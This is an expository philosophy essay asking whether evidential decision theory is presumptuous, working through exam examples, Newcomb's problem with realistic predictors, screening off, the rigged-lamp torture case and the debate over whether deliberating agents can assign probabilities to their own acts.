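# Is Evidential Decision Theory Presumptuous? What an Agent May Infer from Its Own Choice

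## What evidential decision theory asks an agent to know about itself

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's possible acts by how good the world probably is given that she does them. It therefore treats her own act as evidence, like anything else she might learn. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), took shape in the late 1970s and early 1980s. CDT ranks acts by their expected effects, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence.

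The two theories agree about most choices. When they disagree, EDT has the agent draw a conclusion about the world from the fact that she is choosing as she is. A critic may find this presumptuous, doubting that she knows enough about herself to draw that conclusion. To judge whether the critic is right, we first need to know what EDT requires as input.

### How the two theories value an act

Both theories start from the same materials. The agent has several acts open to her and is unsure which of several states the world is in, where exactly one of the states obtains. An act and a state together fix an outcome. Utilities are numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome, and credences are her degrees of belief, which obey the rules of probability. P(S) is her credence in state S, and P(S|A) is the probability of S given that she does act A. For EDT the value of an act is

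$$V(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A)\, u(A,S)$$

That is, take each state, multiply its probability given the act by the utility of doing the act in that state, and add up the products. CDT has the same sum with unconditional probabilities:

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\, u(A,K)$$

Here the states K must be causally independent of what the agent does, whereas EDT works with any division of the possibilities.

An exam shows why the restriction matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail. If she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is wasted too, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on a case like hers, with the utility of each outcome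 first and its probability given the act in brackets:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| She does not study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

We can calculate EDT's recommendation directly from the table. Studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

"She passes" and "she fails" cannot serve as the states in CDT, because passing depends on studying. David Lewis, one of the philosophers who built the theory, used dependency hypotheses as the states instead. Each is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on her acts. Suppose the student gives credence 0.2 to the hypothesis that she would pass either way, 0.7 to passing only if she studied, and 0.1 to failing regardless. If she studies, she passes under the first two hypotheses, which have a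 combined probability of 0.9. If she does not, she passes only under the first. CDT therefore gives the same values as EDT, 0.1 and −0.6.

### Good news and good results

That agreement assumes that the student's choice gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose instead that a last evening of study makes no difference to anyone's result. Conscientious students have kept up all year and would pass without it, but they are also the ones who study on the last evening. The probability of passing is still 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she does not, so EDT's values are unchanged and it still recommends studying. CDT now recommends taking the evening off, because a free evening is better for her by 4 units of utility if she is going to pass and by 6 if she is going to fail. According to CDT, this argument is sound here, although it was a mistake in the first version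 of the case.

V(A) measures how glad the agent would be to learn that she had done A. Philosophers call this the act's news value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the term's contrast with utility to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's value as news from how effectively it gets the agent what she wants. Jeffrey held that preferring an act as a piece of news and preferring it as an act come to the same thing, "for you make the news".

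*Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981) objects that evidential decision theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, the student in the second version of the exam case gives up her evening to get a good sign about a result she cannot affect. Lewis himself aimed the objection at Newcomb problems, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to choose.

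Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, locates the dispute in a single term. He splits each state into K, the factors that do not lie causally downstream of the act, and C, the factors that do. EDT's formula then becomes

$$V(A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A) \sum_C P(C \mid K A)\, u(K,C,A)$$

EDT and CDT have the same inner sum, which covers what the act may bring about. The only difference is that CDT uses P(K) where EDT uses P(K|A). So any presumption that is in EDT but not in CDT must come from P(K|A), the probability of K, which the agent cannot affect, given that she does A.

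Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think EDT is flawed, but in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they give the evidentialist a decent answer to the charge that it is irrational to let P(K|A) count. An agent who wants to know how well she would do by performing A should consider only the worlds in which she performs A, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K|A). Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that Newcomb's problem does not settle the matter, and they offer their own case, in which managing the news is harder to excuse.

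John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and they will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. A lamp flashes once in each of two rounds. It flashes green nine times in ten after heads and red nine times in ten after tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay a dollar to rig the lamp so that it flashes red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he now sees red. If he does not pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he pays, he must allow that the lamp may have flashed green earlier, in which case the green and the red cancel out and the chance of torture is only 0.5. His credence given that he pays is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about torture and little enough about the dollar, even though paying cannot change how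 the coin landed.

The case requires only that John have a firm opinion about his own habits. It involves no predictor, and Isaacs and Levinstein add that he need not be certain of it. They concede that the argument against EDT fails if, as some philosophers hold, evidence about one's own position in time cannot bear on what the world as a whole is like. John's credence in escaping torture would then be no higher given that he pays.

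### When an act stops being evidence

An act can be evidence for something it does not cause, as one toss of a coin can be evidence about the next. Take a coin that is biased nine to one, with even odds on which way. A first toss of heads lifts the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82. Now let someone reveal that the bias is towards heads. The probability of heads on the second toss is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 whether the first came up heads or tails. The bias screens off the first toss from the second. In general, X screens off an act A from a state S when, once X is known, learning A does not change the probability of S:

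$$P(S \mid A, X) = P(S \mid X)$$

EDT and CDT can agree when what an agent knows about herself screens off her act from the outcome. If the student in the second exam case already knows how conscientious she has been all year, and studying is linked to passing only through that, then her decision to study tonight tells her nothing more about her result. P(K|A) equals P(K), the two formulas give the same values, and EDT, like CDT, recommends the evening off. EDT's advice to the student therefore depends on how much she knows about herself before she chooses. If she knows little, her act is evidence about her result, and EDT gives weight to that evidence. Any complaint that EDT requires self-knowledge has to account for the theory's most controversial advice being for agents who partly lack it.

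### The probability of an act and the probability given an act

EDT's formula uses P(S|A), the probability of a state S on the supposition that the agent does A. This is easy to confuse with the act probability P(A), her credence that she will do A, which the formula does not contain. The student can therefore evaluate studying without any view on how likely she is to study.

If conditional probability is defined as the ratio P(S and A) divided by P(A), the agent must give each act she evaluates a probability above zero, since nobody can divide by zero. A program that can prove it will not do a certain act therefore has trouble evaluating that act. But as long as P(A) is above zero, its size makes no difference to the value of the act. Suppose a student thinks she is 50% likely to study and has credence 0.45 that she will study and pass. Her credence that she will pass if she studies is 0.45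 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. Another student, who thinks she is only 10% likely to study and has credence 0.09 that she will do both, gets the same result, since 0.09 divided by 0.1 is also 0.9. A theorist can also take conditional probability as the basic notion, in which case even the requirement of a probability above zero may go.

CDT's values, rather than EDT's, depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. Gallow makes this point with Newcomb's problem, and the second exam case also shows it. Let *a* be the student's credence that she will study. Her unconditional credence that she will pass is 0.9*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), or 0.2 + 0.7*a*. CDT then values studying at −6.2 + 6.3*a* and not studying at −0.6 + 4.9*a*. Both values rise as she grows more confident that she will study, but not studying always has the higher value. EDT's values, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying,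 do not depend on *a*. They equal CDT's value for studying when she is certain that she will study (*a* = 1) and its value for not studying when she is certain that she will not (*a* = 0). In other decisions, CDT's ranking of the acts can change with *a*. Isaacs and Levinstein note that some formulations of CDT avoid probabilities for acts, so the dependence may come from a particular formulation rather than from CDT itself.

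### Three charges and a counter-charge

The complaint that EDT is presumptuous can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched. (The "presumptuous philosopher" of anthropic reasoning, who favours a theory of the universe merely because it implies more observers, illustrates a different objection, one to a rule for weighing evidence about one's own existence.)

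One objection is that EDT needs act probabilities, which a deliberating agent cannot or should not have because she is still deciding what to do. P(A) does not appear in the formula, but this does not fully answer the objection. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that the standard decision theory of economists gives probabilities to states but not to acts, whereas Jeffrey made acts into propositions that can have probabilities like any others. A critic can object to Jeffrey's treatment of acts as propositions. Cases in which someone offers the agent a bet on her own choice, or in which she is already certain what she will do, test the objection.

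A critic may instead accept the agent's probabilities for her own acts and ask how she arrived at P(S|A). According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), she can estimate it by observing similar agents who face the same decision and recording what they did and how they fared. The charge about typicality is that she has no warrant for applying statistics about other people's choices to her own, since she may be unlike them or have different reasons for choosing. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma both test this charge. In Newcomb's problem, she has to decide whether a predictor's record with other people applies to her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she treats her own choice as evidence of what another player will do.

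Defenders of EDT often say that in realistic cases an agent already knows her own desires, as a student may already know how conscientious she is. This knowledge screens off her act from whatever it would otherwise indicate, they argue, so EDT never gives the strange advice. Critics object that EDT then gives acceptable advice only to agents who know their own motives unrealistically well. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the premises of one such defence, including that a rational agent is fully aware, or aware enough, of her beliefs, desires and deliberation. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* drops the assumption that mental states are luminous, meaning that an agent can always know she is in them, and proposes changes to both EDT and CDT. The test cases are a smoker who may or may not recognise her craving for what it is, and a robot that cannot read its own preferences.

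Evidentialists reply that the presumptuous agent is the one who knows that nearly everyone who made the same choice fared badly, yet expects to do better without being able to point to any difference between herself and them. In their view, she is claiming an exemption from evidence that she would accept about anybody else. This reply is strongest when the agent has no special information about herself and the record of other people is long. It looks more doubtful when the evidence concerns the distant past, as in a bet on whether some earlier state of the world already determined what she would do. In that case it is unclear whether she may treat her act as a sign of that past or has to treat the past as fixed while she chooses.

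## Newcomb's problem: applying a predictor's record to oneself

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined her. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would two-box. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor has usually been right about other people. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969.

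Her choice cannot change what the predictor did. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 instead of nothing. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, however good the predictor is. For EDT the predictor's accuracy matters. Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice. Then

$$V(\text{one box}) = R \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

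$$V(\text{both}) = (1-R) \times 1{,}001{,}000 + R \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,R$$

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. If R is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

So a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Nozick thought the problem was only interesting with a nearly infallible predictor, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees and thinks many people would still take only one.

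R in these formulas must be the agent's own probability that the predictor is right about her choice. Her only evidence about this is the predictor's record with other people, which is why the charge about typicality arises.

### What a 90% hit rate tells one person

Imagine a predictor that sorts people into two equal groups by whether they have had a certain training. Those with the training two-box 90% of the time, and the predictor always predicts that they will two-box. Those without it one-box 90% of the time, and the predictor always predicts that they will one-box. Out of 200 people, 100 will one-box, and 90 of those are untrained and find the million. The other 100 will two-box, and 90 of those are trained and find the opaque box empty. The predictor is therefore right for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

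What EDT recommends to someone facing this predictor depends on whether she knows her group:

| | Chance of the million if she takes one box | Chance of the million if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not know her group | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| She knows she has the training | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She knows she lacks it | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

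Once she knows her group, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, because the group screens off the act from the prediction. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

The predictor's overall hit rate among trained people is also 90%. A trained agent who put this figure into the formulas as R would be mistaken, because the predictor does well with trained people only by making the same guess about all of them, and it is wrong about every one who one-boxes. She needs the predictor's accuracy among one-boxers like her and, separately, among two-boxers like her. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first saw no puzzle in a predictor that is right 90% of the time because he assumed that nearly everyone two-boxes. In that case the predictor could predict two-boxing every time, and the resulting record would give nobody a reason to one-box.

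Most people would fall between the rows of the table, with some idea of their group but no certainty. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because the extra $1,000 from two-boxing is a thousandth of the million. It therefore still recommends one-boxing to an agent who is 99% sure that she has the training. If she one-boxes, that is some evidence that she lacks it, and her probability for the million is about 0.083. If she two-boxes, it is about 0.001. EDT values one-boxing at about $83,000 and two-boxing at about $2,100. It recommends two-boxing only when her probability of lacking the training is below about one in 9,000.

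This helps EDT against the charge about typicality, because the agent needs only a little doubt about which group she is in and does not have to regard herself as typical of the population. But it also means that screening off takes nearly complete knowledge when the stakes are this lopsided, and a critic may dislike a theory whose advice changes only at that point. If the prize were ten times the sure sum instead of a thousand times, the required difference would be 0.1, and ordinary confidence about one's group would more often be enough for screening off.

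### Eye colour and the rich one-boxers

Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a case, Bluecomb, in which all agents know the fact about themselves that screens off their choice from the contents of the opaque box. An observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in that box if he judged her eyes to be blue. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box. Her one-boxing is evidence of blue eyes to a stranger who cannot see them. She already knows their colour, so her choice gives her no evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

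Wells uses Bluecomb against "Why ain'cha rich?", a popular argument that one-boxing must be the smarter choice in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand. In Bluecomb, blue-eyed one-boxers are also richer than green-eyed two-boxers. This is because the observer favours blue eyes, not because they chose well. Suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for anyone with a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have. Wells concludes that these one-boxers are rich because they have E. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about air travel. Nearly everyone in First Class is rich, and anyone may buy a ticket, but that is no reason to buy one.

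I think these analogies succeed against the inference from wealth to rationality. They work less well against EDT itself, because blue-eyed people know their eye colour and passengers know roughly what is in their bank account, while the person in Newcomb's problem does not know whether she has E. If an agent in Bluecomb had never learned her eye colour and had no other clue to it, EDT would recommend one-boxing there too.

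A causalist will find it odd that a mirror should make such a difference, since she would take both boxes whatever colour she saw in it. Wells illustrates this oddity with Viewcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, or pay a fee to choose without looking. If she looks, EDT will recommend taking both boxes whatever she sees, and the opaque box of an agent who takes both is probably empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and probably get the million. With a 90% reliable predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between her expected winnings of $900,000 without looking and $101,000 with looking. Wells admits that if the fee is small, evidentialists still end up richer on average than causalists, so causalists cannot use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against them here.

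### A predictor that could exist

The two-group predictor is a simplified example, and one might doubt that any real chooser could be in the position of its ignorant agent. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez challenged EDT's critics to describe a case fully and to explain how a rational chooser could come to have the probabilities the case requires, a challenge that Neal takes up.

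Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, how tall they are and how large their brain is. It then has to find out how often people in each category one-box. People often don't do what they said they would, so the predictor has to trick a large sample into believing they face the real problem, and watch what they take. Neal grants that this would take a lot of money and a willingness to deceive people, but no unknown technology. The accuracy the predictor announces may affect how people choose, so it repeats the exercise until the announced figure is one it can achieve.

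The predictor also has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which requires randomising. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice in each person's category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 14% of the large one, it is right about 77% of each.

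There is a little experimental evidence that people are predictable in this way. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program, which did not actually exist, had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal warns that they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, so the figure is probably too high. But it is far above 50.05%, and he regards it as practically certain that a predictor with ordinary biographical data and crude brain measurements could beat that threshold.

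### What the chooser knows about the prediction

Neal requires more than an accurate predictor for a true Newcomb problem. He distinguishes the frequency of correct predictions that an outside observer would report from the probability of a correct prediction that the chooser should have, given everything else she knows. He requires that nothing she knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice, though he allows small departures. Whether a chooser could meet this requirement depends on what she knows about the predictor's method.

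An agent who already knows her category and how the predictor treats it can't use the predictor's record to infer the prediction from her own choice. Neal's example comes from a story that Christopher Viger and colleagues wrote to make fun of two-boxers. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She takes both boxes, as EDT would also have advised, and leaves with $1,000. Neal then supposes that she is a former military intelligence officer who is new to philosophy and has no idea what her fellow students think. If she considers herself a typical student, her choice is evidence about theirs and therefore about the prediction. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, the oracle's 99% success rate with philosophy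 students may be little evidence about her own case.

Someone who does not know her category meets the requirement exactly, even if she knows everything else about the method. It would be hard to keep her from knowing her category if it were based on age or height, but easy if it were based on brain volume or gene variants.

A chooser may also know her category but have no idea how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is then a sample of one. If she one-boxes, she should think it more likely that people in her category usually one-box, and so more likely that the predictor expected her to. Neal calculates the probability she should give to the prediction being correct when the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7. With two categories of equal size and no prior reason to expect them to differ, it is exactly 0.7. If the categories hold 80% and 20% of the population, it is 0.72 for someone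 in the large one and 0.63 for someone in the small one.

Real people also know much about themselves that the predictor does not, and Neal considers this the biggest threat to his scheme. The chooser may have read Nozick's paper, or have thought of what seems to her a particularly clever argument for two-boxing. Neal models such facts by dividing people into further categories that the predictor ignores. If half the population shares her category, her probability that the prediction is correct can stay at 0.7, but if only 20% do, it drops to 0.56, because the predictor's data come mostly from people unlike her.

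Even so, EDT would have her take one box. A figure of 0.56 means the million has a probability of 0.56 if she one-boxes and 0.44 if she two-boxes, and a difference of 0.001 would have been enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. In the most lopsided of Neal's examples, the chooser is in the smaller of two categories and has different expectations about each. The million then has a probability of 0.77 if she one-boxes and 0.71 if she two-boxes. By Neal's standard this is no longer a proper Newcomb problem, but EDT still disagrees with CDT, because it values one-boxing at about $769,000 and two-boxing at about $714,000. The two theories therefore disagree for more people than Neal's strict requirement suggests, including many with good reason to think themselves unusual.

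### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal accepts that the chooser in his scenarios should expect the opaque box to be empty as she reaches for both boxes, but he says she should take both anyway. To make this more convincing, he offers an impersonal version in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would one-box, and leaves every one empty if most would two-box. The participants learn only that 80% of people would make the same choice, not which choice it is.

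A participant who considers both possibilities equally likely, and herself typical, can apply Bayes's rule. The probability that most people one-box, given that she does, is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, and one-boxers can't argue that two-boxers end up poorer. One-boxers expect more money than two-boxers do only because each agent takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

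In the standard problem people do get different predictions, and Neal argues that this changes nothing important. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, church and reading. Some of these differences affect how people choose in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor uses them, but the chooser cannot tell how. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how her choice was connected to the prediction, she should clearly take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of connections, he concludes that she should also take both when she does not know which set is the actual one. The philosopher John Pollock had argued in the same way about a predictor that relies on a single gene. After a genetic test the agent would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should take both without the test.

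Ahmed replied to Pollock that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so different acts can be rational at the two times. The two-group example shows why EDT permits this. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for both trained and untrained people. But untrained people get the million, and an agent who does not know her group has a probability of 0.9 of being untrained if she one-boxes and 0.1 if she two-boxes. Two-boxing loses its advantage in the total because her probabilities for the groups shift with her act. A causalist objects that her group itself does not change with her act. This is the original disagreement about whether to use P(K|A) or P(K), and Neal's argument will persuade only those who already think that the probabilities of the groups should stay fixed.

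His verdict is different for a nearly perfect predictor. He doubts that a predictor could ever reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 by using categories, and thinks it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of consciousness, on which having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and the agent could not tell whether she was the simulation or the real person. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Assuming that she cares about the real person in either case, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. EDT also recommends one-boxing. The objection that she is relying on statistics about other people does not apply here, because the predictor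 based its prediction on her.

### All the agent's evidence

Evidentialists answer the charge about typicality by saying that P(S|A) is the agent's own probability, based on everything she knows, rather than a frequency read off a table. *Egan and Agents*, a paper that defends a revised form of EDT, explains that her total evidence includes whatever she will learn from the act itself. Hans Reichenbach gave a similar rule for predictions about a single case, recommending the narrowest relevant reference class (the set of cases from which one takes a frequency) for which one has evidence. Someone who knows that she has the training should therefore use the record of trained people rather than that of people in general.

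Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formulates EDT differently, defining both EDT and CDT by averages over a population. His EDT agent asks how people who do an act fare on average. He suspects that some writers had the individual agent's expected utility in mind, but says he found no clear statement of this in the literature. If EDT were defined his way, the charge about typicality would be correct, since a trained agent who knew her group would still go by the 90% figure for everyone. But Neal reports that Ellery Eells had already distinguished beliefs about a randomly chosen participant from beliefs about the person deciding, and held that only the latter matter for her decision. Neal applies EDT in the same way.

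Understood this way, EDT has a good reply to the critic. If the agent knows something that makes the predictor's record irrelevant to her, P(S|A) already reflects it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she knows no such thing, her conclusion does not seem presumptuous. A bystander with the same information would bet at nine to one that a one-boxer will find the million. Neal also needs the inference from the record to the chooser to be sound, because otherwise his scenarios would not be Newcomb problems. He disagrees with EDT about what the agent should do with the conclusion.

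The reply does not supply a number. The narrowest reference class for a real person would contain only her, and nobody has a record of how the predictor does with it. Neal's chooser gets a definite answer because he assumes that she has no prior reason to think the categories differ. Other assumptions change his figures considerably, and EDT does not determine which assumptions are right. A difference of 0.001 is enough to favour one-boxing, so an evidentialist may give up a certain $1,000 because of a correlation too small for any realistic record to establish. I find this the most persuasive form of the charge. CDT faces a milder version of the same difficulty, since it too needs prior probabilities for things nobody has measured, but its advice in Newcomb's problem does not depend on them.

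Some evidentialists would avoid the problem by arguing that a rational agent always has the knowledge that screens off her choice from the prediction, either because she can feel her own inclination (the tickle defence) or because careful deliberation leads her to two-boxing anyway. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, objects instead that analyses which condition on taking a particular option rest on subtly flawed assumptions. He compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you drink it. You have a reason to form the intention, but no reason to drink once you have the money.

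Sjölander shows why this distinction matters for the predictor's record. He argues that which theory a policy-maker should teach to a whole population depends on whether teaching it would change the predictions. She should teach EDT if the probability of a one-boxing prediction would be more than 0.001 higher for people trained in EDT than for people trained in CDT. If the predictor uses only facts that the teaching doesn't affect, such as age, she should teach CDT, and everyone will be $1,000 better off. The predictor's record of success is compatible with either case. Even if teaching EDT would leave people richer, it would do so by influencing the prediction in advance, which an agent already standing in front of the boxes can no longer do.

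### The ostrich without the predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein give two further reasons for doubting that Newcomb's problem proves Lewis's point about managing the news. Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is a mistake, and theories that do not manage the news also recommend it. Functional decision theory evaluates each option by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure selected it. A predictor who anticipates that procedure is responding to it, so the theory treats the prediction as depending on what she decides. Its formula is otherwise like CDT's. Under cohesive decision theory, she should do what she would have wanted to commit herself to at the start of her life, before anyone had predicted anything, which is to one-box. Neither theory recommends one-boxing because it is good news, so the fact that EDT recommends it does not by itself show that EDT is at fault.

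In Isaacs and Levinstein's case of John and the rigged lamp, functional decision theory and CDT both recommend that John keep his dollar. The original version depended on a disputed view about evidence concerning one's own position in time, but Isaacs and Levinstein have a variant that does not. In the variant, a second coin decides whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red flash, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does, so EDT can still recommend paying.

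The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't support EDT here. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can answer it by choosing different reference classes. Two-boxers do better both among people whose opaque box holds the million and among people whose opaque box is empty. An evidentialist can point out that one-boxers mostly find the million, but she can't say anything similar in John's case, because people who pay get tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Those who pay just see more red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-forecasting company to send you some false alarms as well.

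They also distinguish John's payment from paying not to look into the opaque box. An evidentialist who pays not to look prevents her later self from making a choice she now expects to regret. John has no later choice to protect, so his payment gets him only better news.

The case matters for the charge about typicality because John's reference class contains only his own two decisions. Knowing his own desires better would not help him, since what matters is whether he actually pays. If EDT's advice to John is wrong, as it seems to be, the mistake is in how EDT uses the evidence of his act, and he could make it even if he knew himself perfectly well.

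## A bet on one's own choice: whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her acts

A student who is still deciding whether to study may say that she is 50% likely to do it. Some philosophers think she should have no such probability until she has made up her mind. Their slogan, from Isaac Levi, is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, the view's main defenders, allow an agent probabilities for other people's acts and for her own future choices, but not for the acts she is choosing among now. If they are right, the charge about self-prediction is serious, because Jeffrey's version of EDT gives acts probabilities like any other proposition.

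Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the thesis. According to the weak version, which has many supporters, including Jeffrey, a deliberating agent never gives any of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. According to the strong version, she gives her options no probabilities at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong version.

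### What the price of a bet measures

A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to ask the most she would pay for a bet on it. If she would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 in the event of rain tomorrow, her probability for rain is 0.7. Her betting rate is the ratio of that price to the payout.

Now try this with her own choice. She can do A, which is worth 10 to her, or B, which is worth 8. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she does A. She can buy it and then do A, so she gains at any price below 1. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1, as if she were certain to do it. But suppose that the offer is instead a bet that pays 5 if she does B, at a price of 1:

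| | She buys the bet on B | She declines it |
|---|---|---|
| She does A | 9 | 10 |
| She does B | 12 | 8 |

Her best plan is to buy the bet on B and switch to B. She would do this at any price below 3 for a bet that pays 5, so her betting rate for B is 0.6. Her rate for A is 1, so the two rates add up to 1.6, but the probabilities of two acts she can't both do cannot add up to more than 1. Her rate for B also changes with the size of the bet. She gives up 2 by doing B instead of A, so the most she will pay is always 2 less than the payout. If the bet pays 50, she will pay up to 48, a rate of 0.96. If it pays 2, she will pay nothing. The price she accepts therefore reflects how much she prefers A to B, not how likely she thinks she is to do either.

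Spohn made this argument in 1977. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, the agent cares only about the net gain from the bet, not the ratio of price to payout. A bet on B that costs 0.2 and pays 1 has the same ratio as the bet in the table, but she declines it because it raises the value of B only to 8.8. So if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for B.

Rabinowicz finds a gap in the argument. The agent in the table is better off buying the bet only if she then does B. If she thinks she might do A out of habit, she risks ending up with 9 instead of 10. Buying the bet and leaving the act for later is worthwhile only if her probability of doing B is above one third. The argument is meant to show that she has no probabilities for her acts, yet it assumes that she is certain what she will do after buying. This certainty conflicts with the weak thesis, which Levi also accepts and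 which Spohn surely did not mean to deny.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the agent chooses a combination, such as buying the bet and doing B, rather than buying the bet first and wondering about the act afterwards. If the combination is really one of her options, she has no doubt that she can carry it out. If she decides about the bet separately, she is not deliberating about the act at that moment, and Levi accepts that she can have a probability for the act. Rabinowicz had compared her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate but will not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi holds that a motorist with that doubt does not have the option of swerving and accelerating together.

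Levi seems right about his own version of the case, but it shows only that a bet made together with the act does not measure the agent's belief about the act. She may still have the belief. Levi says that his argument assumes that probabilities and betting rates coincide. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that this assumption is false. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, similarly says that wagers make act probabilities hard to measure but do not make them incoherent, in a passage that *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes.

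An offer to bet can change other probabilities too. If a stranger is eager to bet against rain, you may suspect that he has seen a forecast. Theorists usually assume such effects away by imagining a bookmaker with no private information. Rabinowicz looks for a similar device for acts. The agent promises to buy or sell a bet on A at a stated price, whichever the other party demands. Buying would give her a reason to do A and selling a reason not to, but she has no idea which she will have to do, so the promise gives her neither reason. Suppose her probability for A is 0.7 and the bet pays 100. At a price of 60 she could lose by having to sell something she values at 70, and at a price of 80 she could lose by having to buy it. If she guards against the worse possibility, she accepts only a price of 70. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will demand,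 and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, would have her decline even at 70. So the device shows that act probabilities could be connected to betting, but it is not a practical way to measure them.

### Whether a predicted act is still an option

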